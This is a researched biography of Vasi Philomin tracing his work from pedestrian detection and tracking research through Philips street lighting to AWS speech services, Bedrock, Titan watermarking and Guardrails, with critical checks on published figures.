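# Vasi Philomin: a professional biography, from computer vision research to generative AI at Amazon Web Services and Siemens

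## Computer vision research and the years at Philips, to 2017

Vasi (Vasanth) Philomin is a computer scientist and technology executive who has led data and AI at Siemens, the German engineering company, since July 2025. He trained at the University of Maryland in computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. He then spent about 17 years at the Dutch electronics company Philips, first in research and later in charge of a street-lighting business. From 2017 to 2025 he worked at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which rents computing power and software to other organisations. He first ran its managed AI services, which are trained models that AWS hosts and customers use over the internet, paying by use. Later he worked on foundation models, large models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks.

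| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| 2000 | PhD in computer science, University of Maryland |
| By 2002 | Researcher, Philips Research, Briarcliff Manor, New York |
| By 2009 | Philips in Germany, working on 3-D video |
| By 2015, to 2017 | Public Segment Leader, Philips Lighting |
| 2017 to June 2025 | AWS: language and speech services, then generative AI |
| From 1 July 2025 | Head of data and AI, Siemens |

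Philomin's doctoral adviser was Larry Davis, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vasanth Philomin* entry, and the University of Maryland's *PhD Alumni* list confirms the year of his degree. He also holds two master's degrees from Maryland, in mechanical engineering and computer science, according to Siemens's announcement of his appointment. His earliest papers, from 1996 and 1997, were about finding roads in noisy aerial photographs.

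Davis's laboratory built software for observing people, including W4, a system that could track people and their body parts at more than thirty frames a second. W4 needed a fixed camera because it worked largely by comparing each frame with a stored picture of the empty background. When a camera is mounted on a moving car, the whole background moves in the image. Both of Philomin's best-documented research problems start from that difficulty.

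### Finding pedestrians from a moving car

Philomin worked on the first problem with Dariu Gavrila of the carmaker DaimlerChrysler's research division. *Real-time Object Detection For "smart" Vehicles* (Gavrila and Philomin, 1999) describes a method that searched single images for known outlines and so needed no background picture. A year later, Gavrila set out the arithmetic in detail in *Pedestrian Detection from a Moving Vehicle*.

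The program first turns the camera picture into an edge image, which keeps only the pixels where brightness changes sharply. It then applies a distance transform: it replaces every pixel with that pixel's distance to the nearest edge. Edge pixels get 0, their neighbours get 1, and the numbers rise from there. Next it lays a template, a pedestrian's outline stored as a set of points, over this map of distances and averages the numbers under the points. That average is the chamfer distance:

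D(T, I) = (1/|T|) Σ d_I(t)

Here T is the template, I is the image, |T| is the number of template points, and d_I(t) is the distance from point t to the nearest edge in the image. The sum runs over all template points. A low D means a good match, and the program accepts any position where D falls below a chosen threshold.

Suppose the image contains one vertical edge, four pixels tall, in column 5. The template has four points, one per row, with the upper two in column 5 and the lower two in column 6. Their distances from the edge are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the average distance is D = 2/4 = 0.5. If the template moves one column to the right, the distances become 1, 1, 2 and 2, so D = 1.5. If it starts three columns to the right of its original position, D = 3.5. With a threshold of 1, only the first of these positions counts as a match.

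The program uses distances because they make the score rise steadily, here from 0.5 to 3.5, as the match gets worse. If it counted only the template points that land exactly on an edge, it would score two at the first position and zero at both of the others, so the scores would not show which of those two was closer. Because the distance score changes smoothly, the program can use a coarse search to decide where to search more finely.

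Pedestrians come in many shapes, though, and a moving car has to detect them quickly. Testing 900 templates at every position in an image of 300 by 200 pixels would take 54 million comparisons for just one size of pedestrian. To reduce that number, the system arranged the templates in a tree. Before the car drives, software groups similar outlines and picks a prototype for each group, the outline whose greatest distance to the other members is smallest. It then groups the prototypes in the same way to form each higher level of the tree. On the road, the program starts by testing the few prototypes at the top on a widely spaced grid of positions. Where a prototype fits well enough, the program tests the outlines below it on a finer grid around that spot. Otherwise, it skips the entire branch at that position.

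How bad is too bad? Gavrila derived a threshold that cannot lose a correct match:

θ = τ + δ + ½μσ

The first term, τ, is the mismatch allowed in a correct answer. The second, δ, is the largest distance between the prototype and any outline directly below it. The last term is half the diagonal of a grid cell, since the true position may lie that far from the nearest tested point. With τ = 1, δ = 2 and a grid spacing of 4 pixels, θ is about 5.8, so a prototype that scores 7 at some position rules out everything beneath it there. Gavrila found these safe thresholds very conservative. In practice he used his data to set lower ones that let through about 80% of the correct answers at each level of the tree, which made the search faster but missed some pedestrians. The search was about a thousand times faster than brute force.

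The test results are Gavrila's alone. On 900 images in which the pedestrians were mostly unobstructed, the outline search found 60 to 90% of them, with a few false alarms per image. A second program, which analysed the pixels inside each candidate outline, rejected about 90% of the false alarms but also 15% of the correct detections, leaving roughly 51 to 77% of pedestrians found. On a computer with two 450 MHz Pentium processors, the system handled about one frame a second, or three when stereo cameras narrowed the search. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in a second. Gavrila wrote that the work was only the beginning of what a deployable system would need.

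The approach lasted at DaimlerChrysler, where Gavrila and Munder (2006) kept shape-based detection as one module in a longer chain, after a stereo stage that picks out regions of interest. In its March 2026 edition, Paper Digest ranked Gavrila and Philomin's paper twelfth by influence among those from their 1999 conference.

### Following a pedestrian from frame to frame

A tracker uses information from the previous image, whereas detection starts afresh with each one. For tracking, Philomin and his Maryland colleagues adapted an existing algorithm called Condensation, an early example of what engineers now call a particle filter.

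Condensation keeps a large set of samples, each a complete guess at the person's position, rotation, size and body outline. When a new frame arrives, the algorithm picks samples from the old set, favouring the probable ones. It moves each according to a model of how the person is likely to move, adds random noise, and scores the result against the new image. Samples that score well are more likely to be picked for the next frame, so new samples tend to cluster around the better guesses. The set can hold several competing guesses at once, which helps when a person passes behind something.

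The Condensation tracking algorithm works poorly when the target's motion is unknown. When a camera in a car tracks a pedestrian, both move unpredictably, so the motion model needs a lot of noise and the samples must cover a large region. Each extra number needed to describe the pedestrian's outline makes that region harder to fill. In *Quasi-Random Sampling for Condensation*, Philomin, Duraiswami and Davis (2000) therefore spread the samples more evenly instead of trying to predict motion in detail.

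Random points clump and leave gaps, while quasi-random points follow a rule that keeps filling the gaps. On a line from 0 to 1, the simplest such sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. The Halton sequence extends this to many dimensions by using a different number base for each coordinate, as the textbook page *Low-discrepancy sampling methods* describes.

A tracker does not want its samples spread evenly over everything, however. It wants them dense around the likely places. Davis, Philomin and Duraiswami, in *Tracking humans from a moving platform*, also from 2000, solved this by stacking layers. They took the M most promising locations from the previous frame and laid a bell-shaped cloud of quasi-random points around each. One further layer covered the whole space thinly, in case the person did something sudden. To bend an evenly spread value ξ between 0 and 1 into a bell curve with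 centre μ and spread σ, they used

y = μ + √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(2ξ − 1)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. A ξ of 0.5 lands exactly on the centre, and a ξ of 0.84 lands about one σ above it.

They reused the 1999 detector to score each sample. The logarithm of a sample's probability falls in proportion to the average squared distance between its outline and the nearest image edges of the same orientation, so an outline three pixels off at every point gets nine times the penalty of one that is one pixel off.

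Their test used 2,000 samples. The team described the body's outline with eight numbers derived from automatically traced silhouettes, plus its position, rotation and size. They ran the tracker on footage from a moving DaimlerChrysler vehicle and from a panning overhead surveillance camera. In the surveillance footage, the tracker kept following a person whom a pole hid for about a dozen frames. Davis and colleagues reported that it recovered very quickly from failures, but they showed only example sequences and gave no error rates or count of lost targets, so a reader cannot tell how often it failed.

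Philomin and colleagues make a bolder theoretical claim, that the sampling error is on the order of N⁻¹ for N quasi-random samples, against N^(−1/2) for random ones. At N = 2,000 those are 0.0005 and about 0.022, a 45-fold difference. Halving the error would take twice as many quasi-random samples but four times as many random ones.

That comparison leaves out the effect of the number of dimensions, d. The standard worst-case bound for quasi-random sampling is of the order (log N)^d / N. With 2,000 samples, the bound is about 0.004 in one dimension, which is comfortably better than random sampling, but 0.029 in two dimensions, which is worse. In eight dimensions it is more than 5,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. Real errors often fall far below the bound, so the method may well have worked as described, but the theory does not guarantee the N⁻¹ rate for a problem of this size.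 Florida State University, in its material on random-number methods, likewise describes the rigorous bound as "exceedingly large" and sees some advantage for smooth problems with effectively fewer than about 15 dimensions. Experiments would have to show whether pedestrian tracking is such a problem.

### Faces, depth and patents at Philips

At Philips Research in Briarcliff Manor, Philomin's work moved from whole bodies to faces. Recognition systems of the time needed a full frontal view, which cameras in real rooms often don't capture. In *An investigation into the use of partial-faces for face recognition*, Gutta, Philomin and Trajkovic (2002) studied how much recognition suffers when half the face is missing. They used 3,000 images of 150 people and an ensemble of radial basis function networks. Such a network compares a new image with a set of stored centres, each of which responds more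 strongly the closer the image is to it, and identifies the person by adding up the weighted responses.

The networks identified 97% of full faces and 96% of half faces. The team reasonably called the performance the same, although over 3,000 images the difference would mean about 120 mistakes instead of 90. The heads turned no more than five degrees either way, so the test covers missing halves much better than the awkward angles that cause them. *Face recognition from a temporal sequence of face images* (Philomin, Trajkovic and Gutta, 2003), a Philips patent application from September 2001, describes a way to handle those angles by taking several frames of a video, warping each to a frontal view with a generic 3-D head model, and merging them into one sharper picture for the recogniser.

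By 2009 he was working on depth at Philips in Germany. Philips was then developing screens that show 3-D images without glasses. According to Studio Daily's *Philips Touts "3D Intelligent Display" Technology* (2006), each screen took in an ordinary image and a depth map, which gave every part of the picture one of 256 levels of distance. The screen used these to compute nine slightly different views, and a sheet of thin lenses sent a different one to each eye.

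Such a screen needs depth maps, which ordinary film does not include. Depth can be estimated from footage shot with a pair of cameras, because nearer objects shift further sideways between the left and right pictures. Liu and Philomin estimated this shift for video in *Disparity Estimation in Stereo Sequences using Scene Flow*. Existing methods did well on a single pair of frames but did not use the link between one moment and the next. Liu and Philomin estimated how the scene moved in three dimensions and used that as a soft constraint on the following frame. Philomin is also jointly named on patent filings on a 3-D display system and on occlusion data, which describes the background hidden by a foreground object. A screen needs this data to show the scene from slightly to one side.

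His biographies also mention work on robotics and 3-D content for cinema. GOTO's *Vasi Philomin*, a speaker profile from a conference organiser, and TWIML's *Vasi Philomin*, from a machine-learning podcast and community, place this work within Philips's corporate venturing, its programme for starting new businesses in-house. Neither names a film, product or customer, so the commercial outcome remains unknown.

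The biographies also disagree about patents. GOTO credits him with 72 US patents, TWIML with more than 75, and Siemens with more than 100. Some growth is natural because patent offices take years to decide. The US office granted one of his Philips patents in April 2022, about five years after he had left the company. Part of the rise could also come from patents on his work at Amazon, or from someone counting applications as patents. Trea's listing, *Vasanth Philomin*, is too incomplete to resolve the difference. It shows four grants and twenty applications, and omits the 2001 face-recognition filing. Most of the filings have several inventors, so a count does not show who contributed what.

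### Connected street lighting

Philomin's last job at Philips was Public Segment Leader at Philips Lighting, where he sold lighting systems to cities and other public bodies. The main product for streets was CityTouch, launched in 2012.

Philips' October 2015 brochure *Blazing the trail for connected street lighting* explains the CityTouch system through its Los Angeles project. A worker plugs a small node into a standard socket on top of an existing street light of any make. The node reports its location and condition over the mobile phone network, so the city doesn't need to build its own network. Staff can see every connected light and its energy use on a map in a web browser. When a lamp fails, the software sends its position and type to the city's repair system, so a crew can bring the right part. Los Angeles had previously relied on night patrols and about 40,000 calls a year from residents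 to find failed lamps. The city's lighting director, Ed Ebrahimian, chose CityTouch after trying several manufacturers' systems.

TWIML describes Philomin's unit as a $300 million global business that grew by more than 35% a year "for multiple years" while the wider market shrank. At 35% a year, a $300 million business would have been worth about $120 million three years earlier. No independent figure for the unit has been found. The closest available is a company-wide figure from Philips Lighting, which told investors that its Professional Systems & Services had grown by 51% in 2016. This makes fast growth in connected lighting plausible, but it doesn't confirm the $300 million or Philomin's share in it.

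Los Angeles allows a better check, because the city has published its own numbers. According to the cover of the 2015 brochure, the city remotely manages more than 100,000 lights, but the figures inside list 110,000 nodes as "planned". Five years later, in its *LA Lights Strategic Plan 2020-2025*, the Los Angeles Bureau of Street Lighting counted 37,000 working smart nodes on 223,000 street lights, about one in six, and planned only 7,000 more over the next five years. CityTouch was still in use. The lighting company nonetheless advertised 110,000 managed lights in Los Angeles under Interact, its later brand for connected systems. The city's count is more trustworthy because the city runs the lights. It may leave out installed nodes that no longer worked, but it may also include other suppliers' equipment, because the bureau dates its first remote monitoring to 2010, two years before CityTouch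 existed. The project that Philomin's biography lists first among his "key project wins" appears to have reached well under half its planned size.

The evidence on the Jakarta project comes from Philips, which sold the lights. Philips Lighting (2016) announced that it was replacing nearly 90,000 of the city's street lights with connected LEDs in seven months, at about 430 a day, and that officials would be able to dim them by half when traffic was light. These figures are consistent with one another. The Copenhagen Centre on Energy Efficiency later described the project as complete and paid for by the city government, but it took its figures from Philips.

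Philomin (2016) argued for such projects in a company essay, *Smart Cities*. He wrote that light poles, which already have power and stand wherever people live, could carry sensors and wireless equipment for many city services, provided that departments stopped running separate networks and shared their data through open interfaces. He also wrote that LEDs alone cut a street light's energy consumption by 30% or more, and that adding remote management could raise the saving to 70%.

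The Los Angeles Bureau of Street Lighting reported energy savings of 64% from its LED conversion when five in six of its lights had no working node, so most of the saving came from the lamps. For a city like this, the case for the network rested more on quicker repairs than on saving electricity. Philomin's essay mistakenly put the potential saving from converting every street light in the world at "tens of millions of kWh per year", while the same report shows that Los Angeles alone was saving 114 million.

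## Running language and speech services at AWS, 2017 to 2022

Philomin joined AWS in about 2017. When he left in June 2025, Amazon confirmed that he had stayed eight years, according to CP24's *Amazon loses an AWS generative AI boss* (2025). AWS had announced Lex, its service for building chatbots, in November 2016, when he was still at Philips (Fortune, 2016), so he took over at least one existing product. CRN's *AWS Loses Generative AI GM And Amazon Bedrock Leader* (2025) nonetheless credits him with having "pioneered" Lex.

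Two undated biographies show how his job grew. The earlier one, from GOTO, describes him as a general manager in charge of five services and a medical offshoot. Transcribe turns speech into text, Translate converts text between languages, Comprehend picks out information in text, Polly reads text aloud, and Lex holds conversations by text or voice (AWS, 2018). The offshoot, Comprehend Medical, analyses medical text.

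By October 2022 he was vice president of AI services, the title Charrington (2022) used to introduce him on a podcast in *AI-Powered Peer Programming with Vasi Philomin*. The later biography, from TWIML, adds to the list of his services Kendra, which searches a company's own documents, and CodeWhisperer, which suggests code to programmers as they type. It also adds two parts of Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre product: Contact Lens, which analyses calls, and Voice ID, which checks a caller's identity by voice. Two other additions, Monitron and Lookout for Equipment, are unrelated to language and look for signs of failure in factory machines. Monitron uses sensors supplied by Amazon, and Lookout for Equipment uses data from sensors the customer already has. He also managed the Machine Learning Solutions Lab, which, according to CRN, paired customers' staff with AWS's machine-learning experts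 in workshops.

His LinkedIn profile, as quoted by CRN, includes Rekognition, which analyses images, and Textract, which reads scanned documents. The profile gives no dates for either service and the two biographies mention neither, so it is unclear when he was responsible for them. It says he "launched and/or managed" the services it lists, without separating the ones he started from the ones he took over.

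Philomin was responsible for a large group of products, but he shared that responsibility with other managers, and the public record rarely shows which decisions were his. His superior, Swami Sivasubramanian, was in charge of all Amazon's AI and machine-learning services, according to No Jitter's *Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS*. CodeWhisperer had its own general manager, whom Stack Overflow interviewed in *Chatting with the GM of CodeWhisperer, an AI-powered pair programmer for AWS* (2023).

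AWS chose to sell finished services alongside tools for specialists. Data scientists could train their own models with AWS's SageMaker, while Philomin's services were for ordinary software developers, who needed no machine learning experience. A developer could send Transcribe a recording, for example, and get text back. Customers had little control over the models inside these finished services, which was a serious drawback when the models made mistakes. In his interview with Charrington, Philomin discussed how the products fitted together and how CodeWhisperer differed from GitHub Copilot, a competing programming assistant. AWS sponsored the podcast, as TWIML AI acknowledges on the episode's page, so the setting was friendly.

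### One customer call, step by step

A call centre can use several of these services in sequence. Suppose a customer phones and says, "This is the third time I've called, and I'll cancel my account today unless somebody refunds the charge."

The first step is transcription, which AWS describes in *Amazon Transcribe* (2024), a service card (a document on a product's uses and limits). The software identifies the relevant acoustic features of the audio, generates several candidate strings of words, and uses a language model to rank them. Ranking is necessary because different words can sound alike, as in AWS's example of "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach". Transcribe can process a recording or work during the call, and it gives each word a confidence score and a timestamp (AWS, *How Amazon Transcribe works*).

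Text analysis software then scores the customer's words as positive or negative and sorts the call by topic, here a refund. Finally, the software compares the transcript with rules the company has written. One rule might alert a supervisor whenever a caller says "cancel my account". Contact Lens combines these steps for companies that use Amazon Connect.

Now suppose the transcript has "counsel" where the customer said "cancel", and lacks the final "the". The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate:

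WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words the person spoke. The customer spoke 20 words, so one wrong word and one missing word give (1 + 1 + 0) / 20, or 10%.

The two errors count equally towards the 10%, but the missing "the" does no harm. Because of the wrong word, the rule finds no match and the supervisor gets no alert. The sentiment score also loses one of the strongest signs that the customer is unhappy. The later steps use only the text, so they cannot recover the word.

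Error rates can be higher for very short replies. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review of speech recognition in medicine, cites an evaluation in which Google's and Amazon's systems misrecognized sounds such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) more than 90% of the time.

### Error rates for Black and white speakers

In March 2020, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) published the best-known independent test of these systems, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They ran clips from recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and compared the output with human transcripts. Each group had 2,141 clips, matched for speaker age, gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers,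 and every company's system showed a large gap. The error rate was above 50% for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips. Stanford University (2020), where most of the team worked, pointed out that employers use speech recognition to screen job applicants and that courts use it to help transcribe hearings.

The team then looked for the part of the software responsible. The systems' vocabularies covered 98 to 99% of the words either group said, so vocabulary was not the problem. The team could not inspect the companies' language models, so it tested public ones such as GPT-2. These models did poorly on some features of African American Vernacular English, the dialect many of the Black speakers used. For example, they were much worse at predicting "he a pastor" than "he's a pastor". On average, though, they predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than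 the white speakers', partly because the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words.

That left the acoustic model, the part that links sounds to possible words. To test it, the team found 206 phrases of five to eight words that both Black and white speakers had said. Amazon's error rate on them was 18% for Black speakers and 8% for white speakers. Since the words were the same, Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap to pronunciation and rhythm, and thought the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers.

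One problem with this inference is that the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, and the recordings differed too. Researchers had taped the interviews in Princeville, North Carolina, on cassettes in 2004. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) examined whether the origin of the recordings distorts the comparison. Comparing identical phrases doesn't rule this out, since a poor recording of the same words also produces more errors.

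Princeville had the highest median error rate in the study, 38%, but its speakers also had the strongest dialect and were recorded on cassette, so either factor or both could explain the errors. Washington and Rochester are easier to compare because researchers recorded both digitally in 2016. Speakers in Washington used almost twice as many dialect features per word as those in Rochester, and their median error rate was 31%, against 20% in Rochester. Rochester's rate was close to the 15% and 18% in the two Californian locations. Dialect therefore probably accounts for a real part of the gap, though these data don't show how much.

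AWS published its first service cards on 30 November 2022, more than two and a half years later, and Transcribe was one of the three products AWS (2022) chose to start with. In the version current in November 2023, AWS reports an accuracy of 92% or higher for each of 65 groups of speakers, which it defined by age, ancestry, gender and regional dialect. That is good performance if it holds generally, but the measure is lenient. It is an F1 score, which balances the share of words in the transcript that are right against the share of spoken words that the transcript captures. In the call-centre example, 18 of the transcript's 19 words are right and it captures 18 of the 20 spoken, so

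F1 = (2 × 18) / (19 + 20) = 92.3%

A transcript that lost the customer's threat to cancel would therefore pass.

A minimum score can also hide a gap between groups. If the only errors are wrong words, not missing or added ones, a group with an F1 of 96% has a word error rate of 4%, and a group with 92% has one of 8%. Both meet AWS's minimum, although one group's error rate is twice the other's, roughly the ratio that Koenecke and colleagues found. AWS doesn't name the dataset or give each group's score, so outsiders can't check for such a gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies disclose, lists the 2020 disparity as one that the five companies didn't disclose before or after.

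AWS advises customers to test Transcribe on their own recordings and, where appropriate, to have people review transcripts when a decision affects someone's rights or access to essential services. This is sensible, but customers may not be able to fix the problems they find. The main adjustments AWS offers, custom vocabularies and custom language models, help with unusual words and phrases. If the fault lies in the acoustic model, as Koenecke and colleagues concluded, AWS has to correct it.

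Three later studies included Amazon's system. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, had 16 people from the Pacific Northwest read word lists. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, used conversations between nurses and patients at home in New York. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, studied people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage.

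| Study | When the team ran the test | Amazon's word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, identical phrases | By 2020 | Black speakers 18%, white speakers 8% |
| Scott and colleagues | 2022 | African American 9%, white 7%, Chicano 13%, Yakama 12% |
| Mei and colleagues | October 2023 | With aphasia 16%, without 8% |
| Zolnoori and colleagues | By 2024 | Black patients 50%, white patients 33% (medians) |

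The studies tested such different kinds of speech that the rows don't show a trend. Scott and colleagues' test falls most clearly within Philomin's time in charge, and Amazon had the lowest error rate of four companies for every group. But each group had only four people, and single words read in a fixed sentence are far easier to recognize than conversation. The home-care study used real conversation, but its 860 utterances came from just ten patients, and some of its errors arose because the software assigned words to the wrong speaker.

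In that study, Zolnoori and colleagues also measured how transcription errors affected later analysis. They ran the transcripts through a program that counts emotional and other kinds of words, then compared the results with those from human transcripts. Amazon's transcripts exaggerated both positive and negative emotion, more so for Black patients. A system that used those scores to judge a patient's condition would start from distorted data. Amazon's medical version of Transcribe got 10 of 21 medical names wrong, compared with 13 for the general version, but made more errors overall. The team attributed this to AWS having trained it on the language of health professionals.

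Much of the raw gap in the aphasia study had other causes. When Mei and colleagues matched the groups for age, education, background noise and other factors, the gap in Amazon's error rates shrank from eight percentage points to three (12% versus 9%).

None of these tests used a version of Transcribe from after 2024, and newer software isn't necessarily fairer. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech systems that other organisations released between 2021 and 2025. The gap between standard and minority accents of English narrowed significantly on only two of their eight datasets. AWS still warns in its *Amazon Transcribe FAQs* that accented speech may affect accuracy.

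### What became of the services

In June 2026, AWS still listed most of the language services that Philomin ran, including Transcribe, Translate, Polly, Lex, Comprehend Medical and Kendra. But Transcribe no longer stands out for accuracy. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Amazon Transcribe* put its word error rate at 4.1% on a mixture of recordings, compared with 1.7% for the best system listed. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 had a rate of 2.0% and cost less than a third as much. The benchmark doesn't report results by speakers' race or accent.

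The products least like the original five did less well. AWS stopped accepting new customers for Monitron and Lookout for Equipment in October 2024, although it still listed both in 2026. It also announced that it would end support for Voice ID in May 2026. AWS now refers customers who want expert help with Transcribe to its Generative AI Innovation Center instead of its Machine Learning Solutions Lab.

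CodeWhisperer kept its own name for the shortest time. AWS announced a preview in June 2022 and made it generally available in April 2023, as its general manager told Stack Overflow. A year later AWS made it part of Amazon Q Developer, a broader assistant for programmers.

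## Bedrock, Titan and his public views on generative AI, 2023 to 2025

In October 2022 Philomin was still vice president of AI services. By April 2023 he had moved to generative AI (models that produce text, images, code or speech). That month AWS announced Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets customers use foundation models from Amazon and other companies. TechCentral's report on the launch quoted him as vice president of generative AI.

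| Date | Launch |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | AWS announces Bedrock and Titan, Amazon's first family of foundation models on it |
| September 2023 | General release of Bedrock |
| November 2023 | General release of two Titan text models; previews of Titan Image Generator and Guardrails |
| 23 April 2024 | General release of Titan Image Generator and Guardrails |
| August 2024 | Second version of Titan Image Generator |

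Amazon's account of Bedrock's general release confirms the April announcement. Fortune (2023) dates the release to September, and SiliconANGLE (2024) gives the exact day for the image generator.

### What Bedrock does with a request

AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available* shows a complete request to Bedrock. A developer's program sends the name of a model, the prompt "parrot eating a banana", an image size and a few other settings. Bedrock runs the model on Amazon's servers and sends back the picture as data. The developer doesn't have to choose or maintain servers, which Philomin, speaking to TechCentral, called "unneeded complexity from the perspective of the user". He had once been an AWS customer himself. He told GeekWire in November 2023 that CityTouch, the street-lighting system he sold at Philips, ran on AWS.

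To try another company's model, the developer changes the model name in the request. The new model may respond differently to the same prompt, so the developer may have to rewrite and retest the prompt.

AWS also sells tools for building applications with the models. In November 2023, Amazon (2023) announced Knowledge Bases, which lets an application draw on a company's own documents, and Agents, which carries out multistep tasks. In December 2024, Philomin told reporters at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, that "having a model doesn't help you build applications," according to TechRadar's *Does generative AI replace people?*.

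### Why AWS offered other companies' models

Philomin told GeekWire that Bedrock's design came from talking to customers. Companies needed different models for different jobs. They also wanted to know how they could stand out once every competitor could use the same AI, and his answer was that they could adapt a model privately with their own data. Cost was also a problem, because for some uses it could exceed the value of the result.

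Having several models to choose from can lower costs. Suppose a large model costs ten times as much per request as a small one, and the small one can handle nine requests in ten. A company that sends only the hard requests to the large model pays 19% of what it would pay to send everything there, not counting the cost of sorting the requests.

Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, gave much the same reasons in Axios' *Amazon's "any model you want" strategy* (2024). He said AWS had expected many models to exist and customers' own data to make the difference between them. The strategy was therefore the company's, not only Philomin's.

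In April 2024 TechTarget pointed out that Bedrock had no models from OpenAI or Google, so customers who wanted these two suppliers, among the best known, had to go elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported that AWS added a marketplace with about 100 models that December, but a larger selection doesn't help a customer who wants a model that is missing. Comparing so many models also takes work. AWS sold a tool for this, which it said cut the time from weeks to hours.

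The larger commercial risk is that a company hosting other companies' models depends on its suppliers and has less to distinguish it from other hosts. Amazon seems to have been aware of this risk. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025), published six months after Philomin left, described Amazon as trying to show that it was more than a cheap place to run other companies' models.

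### The watermark in Titan's images

Titan Image Generator adds a watermark to every picture it makes, which software can detect but viewers cannot see. In a November 2023 interview with The Verge, reproduced in AIPressRoom's *Amazon joins AI image creation fray with new model*, Philomin linked the watermark to voluntary commitments that Amazon had made at the White House that July. He said it could not be "cropped or compressed out" and was not confined to the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside a picture. Amazon didn't explain at launch what kind of signal the watermark was, and it didn't immediately answer when Gizmodo asked.

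Since April 2024, users have been able to upload an image to Bedrock to check it for the watermark, and the result includes a confidence level. In an AWS demonstration, the tool returned "generated" with high confidence for a picture of an iguana made with Titan, and "not generated" for one of a meerkat made with Stable Diffusion, another company's model.

The meerkat image was also AI-generated, so a negative result means only that the software found no Amazon watermark. The picture may be a photograph, an image from another company's model, or a Titan image whose watermark has become unreadable.

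Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures, of which 300 are AI-generated, including 15 made with Titan. A perfect Titan detector would flag those 15. Of the remaining 985 pictures, 285 (29%) would still be AI-generated, compared with 30% before the check, so the newsroom would have learned almost nothing about whether any of them was AI-generated.

A positive result is much more informative, provided that nobody can forge the watermark. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found a way to put a high-confidence Titan watermark on any image, and to remove the watermark from images that Titan had made. Forgery is arguably the worse problem, because it could make a genuine photograph look fake. AWS had fixed the flaw by 13 September 2024, though other methods may exist. In its documentation, *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, AWS is also more cautious than Philomin was in 2023, warning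 that detection may be less accurate on modified images.

On 12 September 2024, a day before the date HiddenLayer gives for the fix, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) announced that Amazon had joined its steering committee. The coalition sets an open standard for recording where digital content came from. In the announcement, Philomin called the watermark "a discreet mechanism to help reduce the spread of misinformation" (C2PA, 2024). Amazon also began attaching the coalition's Content Credentials to Titan's images, as metadata that identify the model, the platform and the type of task (AWS, *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator*, 2024).

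Anyone can read Content Credentials on a public website, whereas the watermark requires Amazon's own detector. But Content Credentials are metadata, which is easy to lose, and AWS acknowledges that the website will not identify a Titan image once someone has removed it. Using both made sense, but they help only with Amazon's images, and someone who wants to mislead people can choose a generator that adds neither.

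### Guardrails

Guardrails are filters that Bedrock customers set up to check a model's inputs and outputs. Customers describe forbidden topics in ordinary language and choose how strictly to filter hate, insults, sexual content and violence, according to Futurum Group's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock Show AWS Gets Generative AI*. The filters can also block or mask personal information. In December 2024, Philomin gave the examples of rules that stop a company's application from discussing competitors or politics.

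Suppose a phone company runs a chatbot on Bedrock and has set it to block comparisons with rival companies and mask phone numbers in answers. If a customer asks, "Is your rival's plan cheaper than mine?", the input check detects the forbidden topic, and the customer gets the company's standard refusal instead of an answer from the model.

The customer then asks why this month's bill went up. This question breaks no rule, so it goes to the model, which drafts a reply about a long call abroad that includes the number dialled. The output check masks the number, and the customer receives the rest of the reply.

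Now the customer asks, "Can I keep my number if I leave?" It's unclear whether that counts as a comparison with a rival. The phone company would probably want the chatbot to answer, but a strict filter might block the question. A looser filter would let it through, along with some questions the company wanted to block.

In April 2024 Philomin told SiliconANGLE that no other cloud provider let customers build safety and privacy protections in a single product (*New Amazon Bedrock offerings provide a new way to fast-track generative AI*, 2024). An industry analyst wrote the article after a briefing from Philomin and didn't test this claim against rivals' products. The article also repeats Amazon's claim that Guardrails blocks "up to 85%" of harmful content, a figure that has risen to 88% in AWS's *Responsible AI*. At those rates, 15 and then 12 of every 100 harmful messages would still get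 through, and "up to" means that a customer may see worse results. The article doesn't say how many harmless messages the filters block by mistake, which readers need to know to judge them, since a filter that blocked everything would also stop all harmful content.

AWS has published fuller results for a different set of filters, the ones inside Titan Image Generator, which customers cannot adjust or switch off. These filters check the prompt before the model generates an image, then check the image. AWS's service card, *Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2025), reports that they block 90% of harmful prompts in one of the company's tests. The first version also rejected 23% of harmless everyday nouns and short phrases. After customers complained about blocked prompts, AWS reduced this to 8.5% in the second version.

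The filters blocked 78.9% of the toxic prompts in a set of about 2,000 prompts. AWS misleadingly writes in the card that they block 96.7% of the toxic content, "with 78.9% recall". AWS defines recall as the share of toxic prompts that the filters block, and the 96.7% is accuracy, the share of all prompts, toxic or harmless, that they handled correctly.

Accuracy looks so high because most of the prompts were harmless. The filters missed 21.1% of the toxic prompts but misclassified only 3.3% of all prompts, so toxic prompts made up at most about 16% of the total (3.3 / 21.1). A filter that blocked nothing would have been at least 84% accurate on the same test.

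### Training data and copyright

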